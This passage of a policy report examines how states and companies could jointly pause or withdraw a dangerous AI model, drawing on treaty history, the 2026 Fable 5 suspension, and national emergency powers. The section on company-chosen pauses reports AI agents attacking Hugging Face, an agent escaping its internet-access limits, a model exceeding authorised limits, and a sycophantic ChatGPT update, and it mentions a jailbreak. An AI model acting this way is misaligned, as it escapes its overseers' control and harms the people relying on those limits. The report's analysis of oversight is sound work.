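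The members could combine the two. A positive test by B would start a seven-day pause unless 31 of the 41 members voted to stop it, and a second team would repeat the test during that week. The agreement could allow only one pause for each model unless new evidence appeared, so that a rival couldn't start one after another. The pause would lapse after seven days unless 21 members voted to extend it, and A could not vote on the extension. In the first case of the illustration, the extension would pass by 24 votes to 11.

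Officials might also be more willing to trigger the automatic step if it is small. The compulsory oil cuts and the challenge inspections are drastic, and nobody has triggered either. The sanctions on Iran are an exception, but Britain, France and Germany triggered their return under a deadline, because their right to do so would have lapsed seven weeks later.

The IEA's agreement also ends compulsory cuts when the Secretariat finds that a shortage has fallen below the trigger, unless a large majority votes to keep them. A pause could likewise end without another meeting once the model passed a second test.

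If A were the United States or China, it might refuse to join a body that could extend a ban without its consent. The other members could offer A a veto over the extension but not over the first seven days. This would be a serious weakness, because A could protect its company from a lasting international ban. But B would still get its second test, and C and D would see the result before A could block the extension.

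## Whether states have kept promises of joint action

If the council voted to extend the pause, D would still have to order its hosting companies to obey, and its ministers might prefer to do nothing. Supporters of a binding treaty expect that a legal duty would make governments act. Governments disregarded the World Health Organization's advice on Ebola and COVID-19, but that advice was not binding. Collective security is a fairer test of whether a legal duty works, because states have promised in treaties to act together against an aggressor and later had to decide whether to keep that promise.

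### The League of Nations and Italy's oil

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace after the First World War, had the strictest wording. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises automatically committed an act of war against all the others. The other members promised to cut off all trade and financial relations with it "immediately". The duty to fight was weaker, because the League's Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute. Members also promised to help one another bear the losses from sanctions. The full text is in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

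Members began to soften the duty within two years. *Economic Sanctions*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reprints 19 resolutions that the League adopted in October 1921. The fourth let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, although a member that found one still had to act. Others allowed the Council to recommend a starting date for sanctions, let some countries join late, and provided for pressure to increase in stages. The League meant the resolutions as guidance until amendments to Article 16 took effect. The amendments never did, so the treaty still required a complete and immediate break while the agreed guidance allowed a gradual one.

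On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations. A committee of six Council members examined the facts and concluded that Italy had gone to war in breach of the League's Covenant. On 7 October every Council member except Italy accepted this conclusion, while the Italian representative protested at the speed of the decision, according to a parliamentary paper from the National Library of New Zealand. Fifty governments then agreed to act, with only Italy against and three abstaining.

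The sanctions took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* describes how members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and banned exporting to it certain materials useful in war. Nearly all complied. A binding commitment had produced joint action against a major power, at some cost to those who took part. Yugoslavia, which had sold Italy about a fifth of its exports, lost most of that trade.

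But members went on selling Italy oil, coal, steel and pig iron, although the Covenant called for an end to all trade. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* recounts Winston Churchill's complaint that members had banned the export to Italy of aluminium, almost the only metal it produced in surplus.

Oil was the most important omission, because the Italian army in Ethiopia depended on trucks, tanks and aircraft. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, gives several reasons. An embargo might have provoked Italy into attacking League members, and France wanted to keep Italy as an informal military ally. The United States, which was not a member, produced two-thirds of the world's oil, and President Roosevelt had no legal power to stop sales to Italy. American shipments rose fivefold.

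In February 1936 a League of Nations committee of experts estimated that Italy had enough oil for three to three and a half months. The committee concluded that an oil embargo would work if the United States held its exports to their normal level before 1935, according to *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*. If League members acted alone, the committee expected an embargo only to make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy.

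It is still unclear whether they were right. Ristuccia's working paper concluded that a League embargo on crude oil would have failed without active American help. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), also considered fuel oil and the residues that refineries used, and found that an embargo could have succeeded if the United States had kept its exports at peacetime levels. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that sanctions on such materials would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week". Italy's three months of stocks make that timing implausible, but he evidently took the threat seriously.

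The League had no oil, ships or troops of its own, so the outcome depended mainly on Britain and France. Holt, in *‘No more Hoares to Paris’*, explains that Britain had few interests in Ethiopia and wanted Italy's friendship against Germany, while British voters wanted the Covenant upheld. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary and the French premier drew up a plan to put two-thirds of Ethiopia under Italian control. The British cabinet approved it, then dropped it after a public outcry. On 2 March 1936 the new foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo, but opponents in both cabinets blocked it. According to Hansard (1936), he was still telling Parliament on 6 April that the question lay with a League committee. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May, and the League ended the sanctions in July.

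League members moved faster when a measure required very little of them, as expulsion did. After the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, the Council took two weeks to expel it from the League, but the expulsion did not stop the war.

### Locarno and the Rhineland

The Locarno treaty of 1925 covered a single region and named the countries that had to help. France, Belgium and Germany promised not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the promise. The treaty also protected the demilitarised Rhineland, a strip of western Germany where the peace settlement of 1919 barred Germany from keeping troops.

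Article 4 of the *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* provided two procedures, which the Office of the Historian reproduces in full.

- A country that alleged a violation had to bring it before the League Council at once. If the Council was satisfied that the violation had occurred, it would notify the signatories, and each of them had to assist the victim immediately.
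- If the violation was "flagrant", the signatories had to help without waiting for the Council. Each would first satisfy itself that the act was unprovoked aggression and that the situation required immediate action.

Negotiators meant the second procedure for emergencies in which a week of meetings in Geneva might be a fatal delay. But it let each guarantor, instead of the Council, judge whether a violation was flagrant, so a government that did not want to fight could decide that it was not.

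On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. The same day he offered his neighbours a 25-year non-aggression pact and said Germany was willing to rejoin the League (U.S. Naval Institute, 1955). The offers gave other governments something to discuss instead of a military response. The troops were also on German soil and had not fired on anyone, so a guarantor could question whether sending them was aggression.

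No one seriously disputed the breach. Eden called it "patent and incontestable", according to Papers Past. France took the first route and went to the Council, where its foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, argued that once members had established the violation, the guarantors would be obliged to help France and Belgium (Papers Past printed his speech). On 19 March, only 12 days after the breach, the Council found Germany in violation by 11 votes to none, with Chile abstaining, as Papers Past's *European Crisis* reported.

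The guarantors did nothing to remove the German troops. Britain preferred to negotiate, and much of its fleet was in the Mediterranean because of the dispute with Italy. Italy did not want to help enforce a treaty on behalf of countries that were punishing it with League sanctions, which Eden, five days before the Germans marched, had proposed extending to oil. France had a large army but no small force ready for a quick operation. Its generals wanted to mobilise first, which would have been expensive and alarming a few weeks before an election, and its ministers would not act without Britain.

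The Rhineland crisis is the clearest evidence against relying on a binding duty alone. The obligation was specific, the finding was nearly unanimous, and the victim asked for help, yet the promised help did not come. Similarly, C and D might have left the model online even if a second team of testers had confirmed B's result and every government had believed it.

### The forces that the UN never received

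States knew this history in 1945, and they tried to provide the means for joint action in advance through the UN Charter. The Security Council determines whether there is a threat to peace, and Article 42 lets it use military force if other measures are inadequate. In Article 43, all members undertook to make troops and facilities available to the Council "on its call". Special agreements, which the Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible", would set out the details.

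The Council gave this task to a committee of the five permanent members' military chiefs. In 1947 they could not agree on where the troops should be based or how large each country's share should be. The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equal forces, so that none could dominate, while the United States wanted each to supply whatever it was best able to provide. By 1948 the talks had stalled, and no UN member has ever concluded an agreement under Article 43. Without one, a member has no duty to send troops. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it established a council at once but left its testers, money and legal powers to later agreements.

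The Council instead began to authorise willing states to act. When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, the Council determined the same day that the invasion was a breach of the peace. Two days later it recommended that members help South Korea, and in July it asked them to put their forces under American command. The Soviet Union could have vetoed all this but was boycotting the Council over China's seat. President Truman announced American air and naval support hours before the vote on 27 June, so the recommendation can't have caused that decision. The vote may still have helped him recruit others, since 15 more countries eventually sent combat troops.

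After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the UN Security Council took four days to ban nearly all trade with Iraq. The ban covered oil, which the League of Nations had never managed to include in its sanctions. This time the largest economies belonged to the UN and supported the embargo, and Saudi Arabia pumped more oil to make up for the loss. In November the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition attacked two days after the deadline and drove Iraq out by the end of February.

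Other governments, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion of the estimated $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States. Japan and Germany sent no combat troops to fight Iraq, so paying allowed them to contribute in a way their voters would accept.

Authorisation achieves nothing when no capable state is willing to act. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council approved a larger peacekeeping force. Nineteen governments had told the UN that they would keep troops on standby for such missions, but they had reserved the right to refuse any request. None of them agreed to send troops to Rwanda.

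### Why NATO's promise is loosely worded

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949, according to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". An ally could therefore send only medical supplies and still claim to have kept its promise. Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty in accordance with their own constitutional processes.

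In 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had promised one another "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power", and they hoped for a similar promise from the United States. American senators objected that an automatic duty to fight would take away Congress's constitutional power to declare war. As a compromise, the North Atlantic Treaty mentions armed force but does not require it. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13.

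Thirty years earlier, the Senate had kept the United States out of the League, partly because many senators feared the Covenant would commit American troops to foreign wars. The Covenant's strong wording helped keep out the country whose oil mattered most in 1936. A strict AI treaty could likewise deter the countries where most frontier developers are based from joining, and a looser one that included them might do more good.

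NATO members have invoked Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001, the day after terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, the allies agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad. They confirmed this on 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence. The allies never waged a joint war under Article 5. They agreed to share intelligence and open their airspace and ports, and they sent seven radar aircraft, with crews from 13 countries, to help patrol American skies until May 2002. The United States began the war in Afghanistan with a coalition of its own choosing.

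This counts as a kept promise, but it was an easy one to keep because the victim was the strongest member and could have fought alone. A Russian attack on Estonia would be a harder test, because the other allies would have to risk a nuclear war for a country of about 1.3 million people.

NATO prepares for that case with standing forces. After the Korean War broke out, the allies created a joint command under an American general and stationed large numbers of American troops in Europe. Since 2017, they have also kept multinational battlegroups in the Baltic states and Poland. These troops are probably too few to stop a full invasion, but an attacker would have to kill British, Canadian or German soldiers in the first hours, which would make it much harder for those countries' governments to stay out. The allies would also already have agreed plans, supply routes and a commander, which France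 lacked in March 1936.

Strong wording achieves little without such preparation, as the European Union's mutual-defence clause shows. The clause obliges members to give a victim "aid and assistance by all the means in their power". When France invoked it after the Paris attacks of November 2015, it had to arrange help with each partner separately because the Union had no joint command to organise it.

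Smaller incidents have not led the allies to invoke Article 5 again. They met on 12 August 2026 to discuss violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, condemned the incidents and expressed solidarity (NATO, 2026). Gândul's *Secretarul NATO nu vrea să dezvăluie când anume ar putea fi activat* reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, refused that autumn to specify which Russian actions would trigger Article 5 and called the article deliberately ambiguous. An enemy that knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. Ambiguity would work less well for AI releases, because most developers are not trying to attack anyone and need to know in advance which models they may publish.

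Even with its standing forces, NATO depends heavily on the intentions of one member. In 2026 the United States decided to withdraw 5,000 soldiers from Germany and cancelled a deployment to Poland, then agreed to send 5,000 there (Antena 3, *Mark Rutte promite un răspuns „devastator” în cazul unui atac asupra NATO*). When a reporter asked President Trump on 2 December whether he was committed to defending NATO under Article 5, he replied only that the allies "know what has to happen" (*Ще защити ли Тръмп страна от НАТО, ако бъде нападната*, 2026). NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said that Russia had never invaded a NATO country because it knew how devastating the response would be. He may be right, but Russia could have had other reasons not to attack.

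### What the kept promises had in common

The table compares six cases by how well the states able to act had prepared the means to do so, and by how much those states wanted to act for their own reasons.

| Case | Preparation | Interest in acting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Strong navies, but no way to cut off American oil | Weak, because Britain and France wanted Italy as a partner | Partial sanctions |
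| Rhineland, 1936 | No force ready for a quick, limited operation | Weak outside France and Belgium | A finding, but no action |
| Korea, 1950 | Modest, with American troops in nearby Japan | Strong | American help within days |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Large forces built for the Cold War | Strong, because of oil and the threat to Saudi Arabia | A trade ban and a successful war |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Troops promised on standby | Weak | No troops from the standby list |
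| United States, 2001 | Shared aircraft and trained crews | Strong | Prompt but limited help |

In these cases, the strength of the legal duty explains very little about whether states acted. The League Covenant and the Locarno treaties had the most demanding wording but drew the weakest responses, while states fought in Korea and Kuwait without any obligation to do so. Loose wording doesn't necessarily make states more reliable, though. The United States could accept a loose promise in the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty partly because both sides already expected it to defend Europe.

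National interest is the explanation that best fits the results. The United States acted in Korea with modest preparation, whereas the governments that had pledged standby forces stayed out of Rwanda despite theirs. But historians judge a government's interests partly from what it did, so the explanation is somewhat circular. Six famous cases are also a poor sample, because a promise that deters an aggressor completely leaves no crisis to include in the table.

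Preparation seems to matter most for governments that are willing but hesitant, because it gives them less time to change their minds and reduces what they risk. Sharing costs has a similar effect. The League's members had promised to do so, but Yugoslavia turned to Germany for much of its replacement trade and became more dependent on Hitler. In the test case, B and C might make D more likely to cooperate by offering its companies cheap access to a safer model. It would be better to agree on this before anyone published a dangerous one.

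### How far the comparison holds for AI

An armed attack is usually obvious, as it was when Iraqi tanks entered Kuwait, but A and B could argue for weeks about what their tests meant. The Locarno guarantors failed to act over the Rhineland even though the breach was clear, so states might do worse when the facts are in doubt. On the other hand, a minister who orders a file removed from a server does not risk soldiers' lives. Governments agreed unanimously on the oil release of March 2026, when the burden on each was acceptable, and a short pause in downloads may be closer to that than to a war.

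A late response would also achieve less against a model release than against an invasion. The coalition could still free Kuwait almost seven months after the invasion because an occupying army can be forced to leave. In that time, copies of a model's weights would have spread too widely to recall, so sanctions on A could at best discourage its companies from publishing the next model.

NATO is a particularly poor guide when the releasing country is a member. Its treaty is designed for attacks from outside and has no procedure for expelling a member. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, its ally Greece left the joint military command in protest and stayed out for six years. The League's rules excluded the accused country's vote, but Italy remained a guarantor of Locarno while under sanctions. An AI agreement could face the same conflict if A were the United States, because the other members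 might depend on American testers, chips and cloud companies to carry out measures against an American developer.

D's position most closely resembles that of the United States when the League considered an oil embargo on Italy. The League's experts thought the embargo could work even if the United States kept selling Italy its usual amount, because Italy needed more oil than that to fight. A partial cut in the supply of a model would achieve much less, because if D kept one copy on a public server, anyone could still download it at no higher price.

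## Who can stop or withdraw a model

Even if D's ministers decide to keep their promise, they will depend mostly on private companies to carry out the pause. A developer controls the servers it runs. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, may run the same model for its own customers, and a hosting site offers the files of open models for download. Each company must obey the state where it operates, which may not be the state that wants the model stopped. Power companies, software makers and laboratories can protect themselves without waiting for the developer or hosts to act, but that leaves the model in circulation.

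### A model on the developer's servers

A developer can suspend a hosted model for everyone, or block particular customers or kinds of request. It usually blocks requests using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger.

A rollback is less drastic than a suspension because the developer sends everyone's requests to an earlier version of the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and it began to roll the update back three days later. A rollback works only if the earlier version is safe and the developer has kept it ready to run.

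A cloud company can sometimes take a model offline when its developer refuses to. In January 2021 Amazon removed the social network Parler from its servers with about a day's notice, because Parler had not dealt with posts encouraging violence. Parler needed about a month to return with another host. A developer of large AI models might need longer, since it would have to find thousands of suitable chips. However, some developers own their data centres and don't depend on a cloud company.

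All these measures are quick and easy to undo, but they can do harm in the meantime, for instance if a hospital relies on the model and has no substitute.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model three days after its release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, in any country, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

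The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send it confidentially and without public consultation. In this case, the department cited a rule on exports for military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

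Neither fits a hosted model well. A foreigner who uses Fable receives answers but not the weights, and Harvard Law Review points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority plausible, although he wrote before the letter became public. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British security researcher lost access.

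The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case, but that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of those models came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that the order did not cover. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results were accurate, the suspension removed very little danger.

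Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days. Fable became available to the public again the next day, although Anthropic still had to restore it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks.

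The standard Fable had to meet is unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but he also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the United States had neither a trusted process for evaluating such risks nor proportionate remedies for them.

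The suspension shows that the developer's home government can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours, without a treaty or a vote. An international agreement could hardly have made the response faster, but it might have obliged Washington to show its evidence to the other governments whose citizens lost access to the model.

### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work in 2026. No government ordered these pauses, and the companies needed no special legal power to stop their own computers.

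- After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) of 31 August.
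- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
- A week later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters carried the news in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

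Shelving a model before release is the most effective of these measures, because no customer relies on it yet and nobody outside the developer has a copy. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch to shelve a model, so developers sometimes do this despite commercial pressure.

But in each case the company had accepted that there was a problem. When outsiders reported a problem with Fable in June, Anthropic disagreed about its importance and kept offering the model until the government ordered it to stop. Companies can also resume whenever they choose. The Paris signatories pledged to build in a means of shutdown, but the pledge leaves the developer to decide when to stop and when to resume. A joint response would therefore need legal orders mainly for cases where the developer disagrees.

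### Taking open weights off the internet

A hosting site can delete a model's files within minutes of deciding to. This stops new downloads from that site and interrupts any in progress, which for a very large model can take hours. The weights of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so downloading them on an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second takes more than 15 hours. Deletion also puts off casual users, who may not know where else to look, but somebody planning an attack has a stronger reason to keep looking.

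In 2023, Meta's efforts to remove leaked copies of its LLaMA model achieved little. Meta had offered the model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on a file-sharing network, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the network had no central server that Meta could ask to remove the rest, and people went on sharing them.

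Users also alter open models and publish the results. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that within about a week of R1's release, users had published more than 500 altered versions on the site, with a total of 2.5 million downloads. An order that named only the original file would not cover these versions. Extending it to every model derived from the original would make it slower to carry out, because someone would have to decide which models counted, and many would be harmless.

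Sites also have to act together. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Users could likewise move a dangerous language model from Hugging Face, an American company, to ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs. The United States and China would each have to act to keep it off both sites.

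Developers can do more before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of several small models. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers deliberately retrained them on the subject, and they withstood over ten times more retraining than models with safeguards added later. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering may also work less well against cyberattacks, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Because it must be done before training, filtering cannot help with a model that is already public.

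After a model is published, governments can still make copies of it less useful. The largest open models need several expensive chips, and many users rent those chips, so cloud companies could refuse to run a banned model. They would have to know what their customers were running, and customers with trade secrets would resist that. Refusal would be most useful against somebody who wanted to run thousands of agents at once, and less useful against a patient attacker, who could buy one suitable machine.

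Defenders can also block the next step in an attack. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) found that AI protein design tools could produce variants of toxins that evaded the software used to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some of the tools were already public, so instead of trying to recall the tools, the researchers worked privately with screening companies to update the software. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to remain harmful. The update can't help when a seller doesn't screen its orders, but it worked without anyone having to find copies of the design tools. This is the main attraction of resilience for governments that cannot withdraw a model.

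### The Conficker Working Group

Companies have organised a cross-border response without a treaty before. In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but millions of computers did not have it. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions from the worm's author.

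Security researchers worked out the lists in advance and began to register the addresses before the author could. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group. It included security companies, universities, ICANN (which coordinates the internet's address system) and several registries that control endings such as .com, among them China's national registry.

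The author replied in March with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than a month to persuade the registries to block these addresses. Most registries agreed, though nobody could compel them to.

According to the group's *Lessons Learned* review (2011), its greatest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines. This success was incomplete because infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another, and in April some installed a program for sending spam. The group's greatest failure, according to the review, was that it could not clean the infected computers. That would have required action from millions of owners, and many machines still carried the worm years later. Participants also reported very little help from governments.

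The group's best feature was that the people able to act already knew whom to call, and AI companies could copy this. Hugging Face, ModelScope and the main cloud companies could keep a shared contact list and agree to pause new downloads for a few days while testers checked a warning. They might do this even when their governments were not talking to each other.

The companies in such a group would have less control over copies of a model than the Conficker group had over the worm. Conficker had to contact outside addresses to receive orders, and registries could block those addresses. A downloaded model can run without contacting its developer or anyone else. The companies could slow its spread, but they could not remove existing copies, just as the Conficker group could not remove the worm from infected computers.

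### Turning a treaty duty into an order

A treaty binds states, but a company in D has to obey it only if D's law requires it to. The United States has broken a treaty duty because of this gap. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because the authorities had violated their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court decided that American courts could not enforce the duty without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it enforceable by himself. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

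States can pass laws in advance that let them act quickly on a joint decision. Since 1945 an American law has allowed the president to cut trade and communications with a country when the UN Security Council orders sanctions, and Britain passed a similar law in 1946. A law of this kind for AI could let a minister order a suspension on the day that participating states approved one. It would need a proper route of appeal. In 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down asset freezes imposed under the 1946 law, partly because the people affected had no effective way to challenge being put on the sanctions list.

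The European Commission can already withdraw models from the EU market. The United States, China and the United Kingdom have quite different powers.

#### The United States

The Fable order shows that Washington can act within hours, but that it relies on a law designed for exports. The export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, as Harvard Law Review notes, so a similar order would probably fail against an open-weight model once the files were public. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the export-control statute excludes the usual court procedure for challenging an agency's decision. The company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A firm called Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June. The statute does not provide compensation, even if the government was wrong.

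The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security a more specific power to order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident", such as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour by the model that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill does not provide for compensation.

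It would not help much with the test case. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system and offer it as a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only published weights would probably fall outside it. Criminals' use of the model would not count as a covered incident either, because the model would be working as its makers intended, as a capable programmer.

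#### China

Chinese regulators have broad powers and use them quickly. Under rules in force since August 2023, they can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the law, and can have network operators block a foreign one. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the main app of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after announcing an investigation into it. People who already had the app could keep using it, much as they could keep using a model they had already downloaded. The app returned to the stores in January 2023, after DiDi had paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

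The 2023 rules cover only AI that a company offers to the public in China, so they may not reach weights published only for foreign users. Officials could still pressure the company informally. A company can challenge an order through administrative review or in court, but the order normally stays in force during the case. Chinese law also allows compensation for an unlawful order to suspend business, covering necessary running costs but generally not lost profits. A company that depends on the state's goodwill may hesitate to claim it.

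#### The United Kingdom

Britain has the weakest specific powers of the three. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs that the government could not require operators of essential services to act against a cyberattack, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give directions that are "necessary and proportionate" for national security. A minister could, for example, tell a power company to remove an intruder from its network. But the power depends on a threat to the recipient's own systems, so it would be easier to use on the grid than on a data centre running the dangerous model without trouble.

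A proposed clause, printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled the requirements they imposed or ordered compensation. In September, a member of the House of Lords proposed a similar power. The government rejected it, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop its development or misuse elsewhere.

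Washington stopped Fable worldwide, and the British government is right that it could not have done the same. But by that argument, only the developer's home country would need to act, and a joint response depends on several countries each closing off the part they control. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government sought wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Those inspections and tests could help Britain detect a danger, but they would not stop a model.

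Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage. These regulations can authorise the seizure of property, with or without compensation. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government used these powers in the Act's first two decades, and a minister might be reluctant to use them for the first time over a disputed test result.

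#### Paying for mistakes

Compensation would matter a good deal in a scheme that acted on early warnings, because members would repeatedly suspend harmless models. With the invented test numbers used earlier, about two in three first alarms would be false. If members compensated companies for their losses, companies would have less reason to fight an order, and ministers would have a reason to keep suspensions short. A poor country might then refuse to act because it could not afford to pay for a mistaken suspension. Members could avoid this by paying from a shared fund.

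### The means available in the test case

In the test case, A can order its company to stop offering the file, if A's law allows it and A accepts the finding. The other three governments can act only on their own territory.

The table assumes that the company cooperates or that a domestic law already allows the order. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Speed | Can it be undone? |
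|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend or roll back a hosted model | The developer and any cloud company that also serves the model | Hours | Yes, though users lose the service meanwhile |
| Limit a hosted model to certain users or requests | The developer | Hours, or weeks if it needs identity checks or a new classifier | Yes |
| Pause training or cancel a release | The developer | Hours | Yes, at the cost of lost time and sales |
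| Delete open weights from a download site | The hosting site | Minutes for one site, days for many | Yes, but existing copies remain throughout |
| Refuse computing power to people running a banned model | Cloud companies | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Repair the systems under threat | Software makers and whoever operates the systems | Days for software, years for some equipment | There is rarely a reason to |
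| Update the screening of synthetic DNA orders | Screening companies and DNA sellers | Months | Yes |
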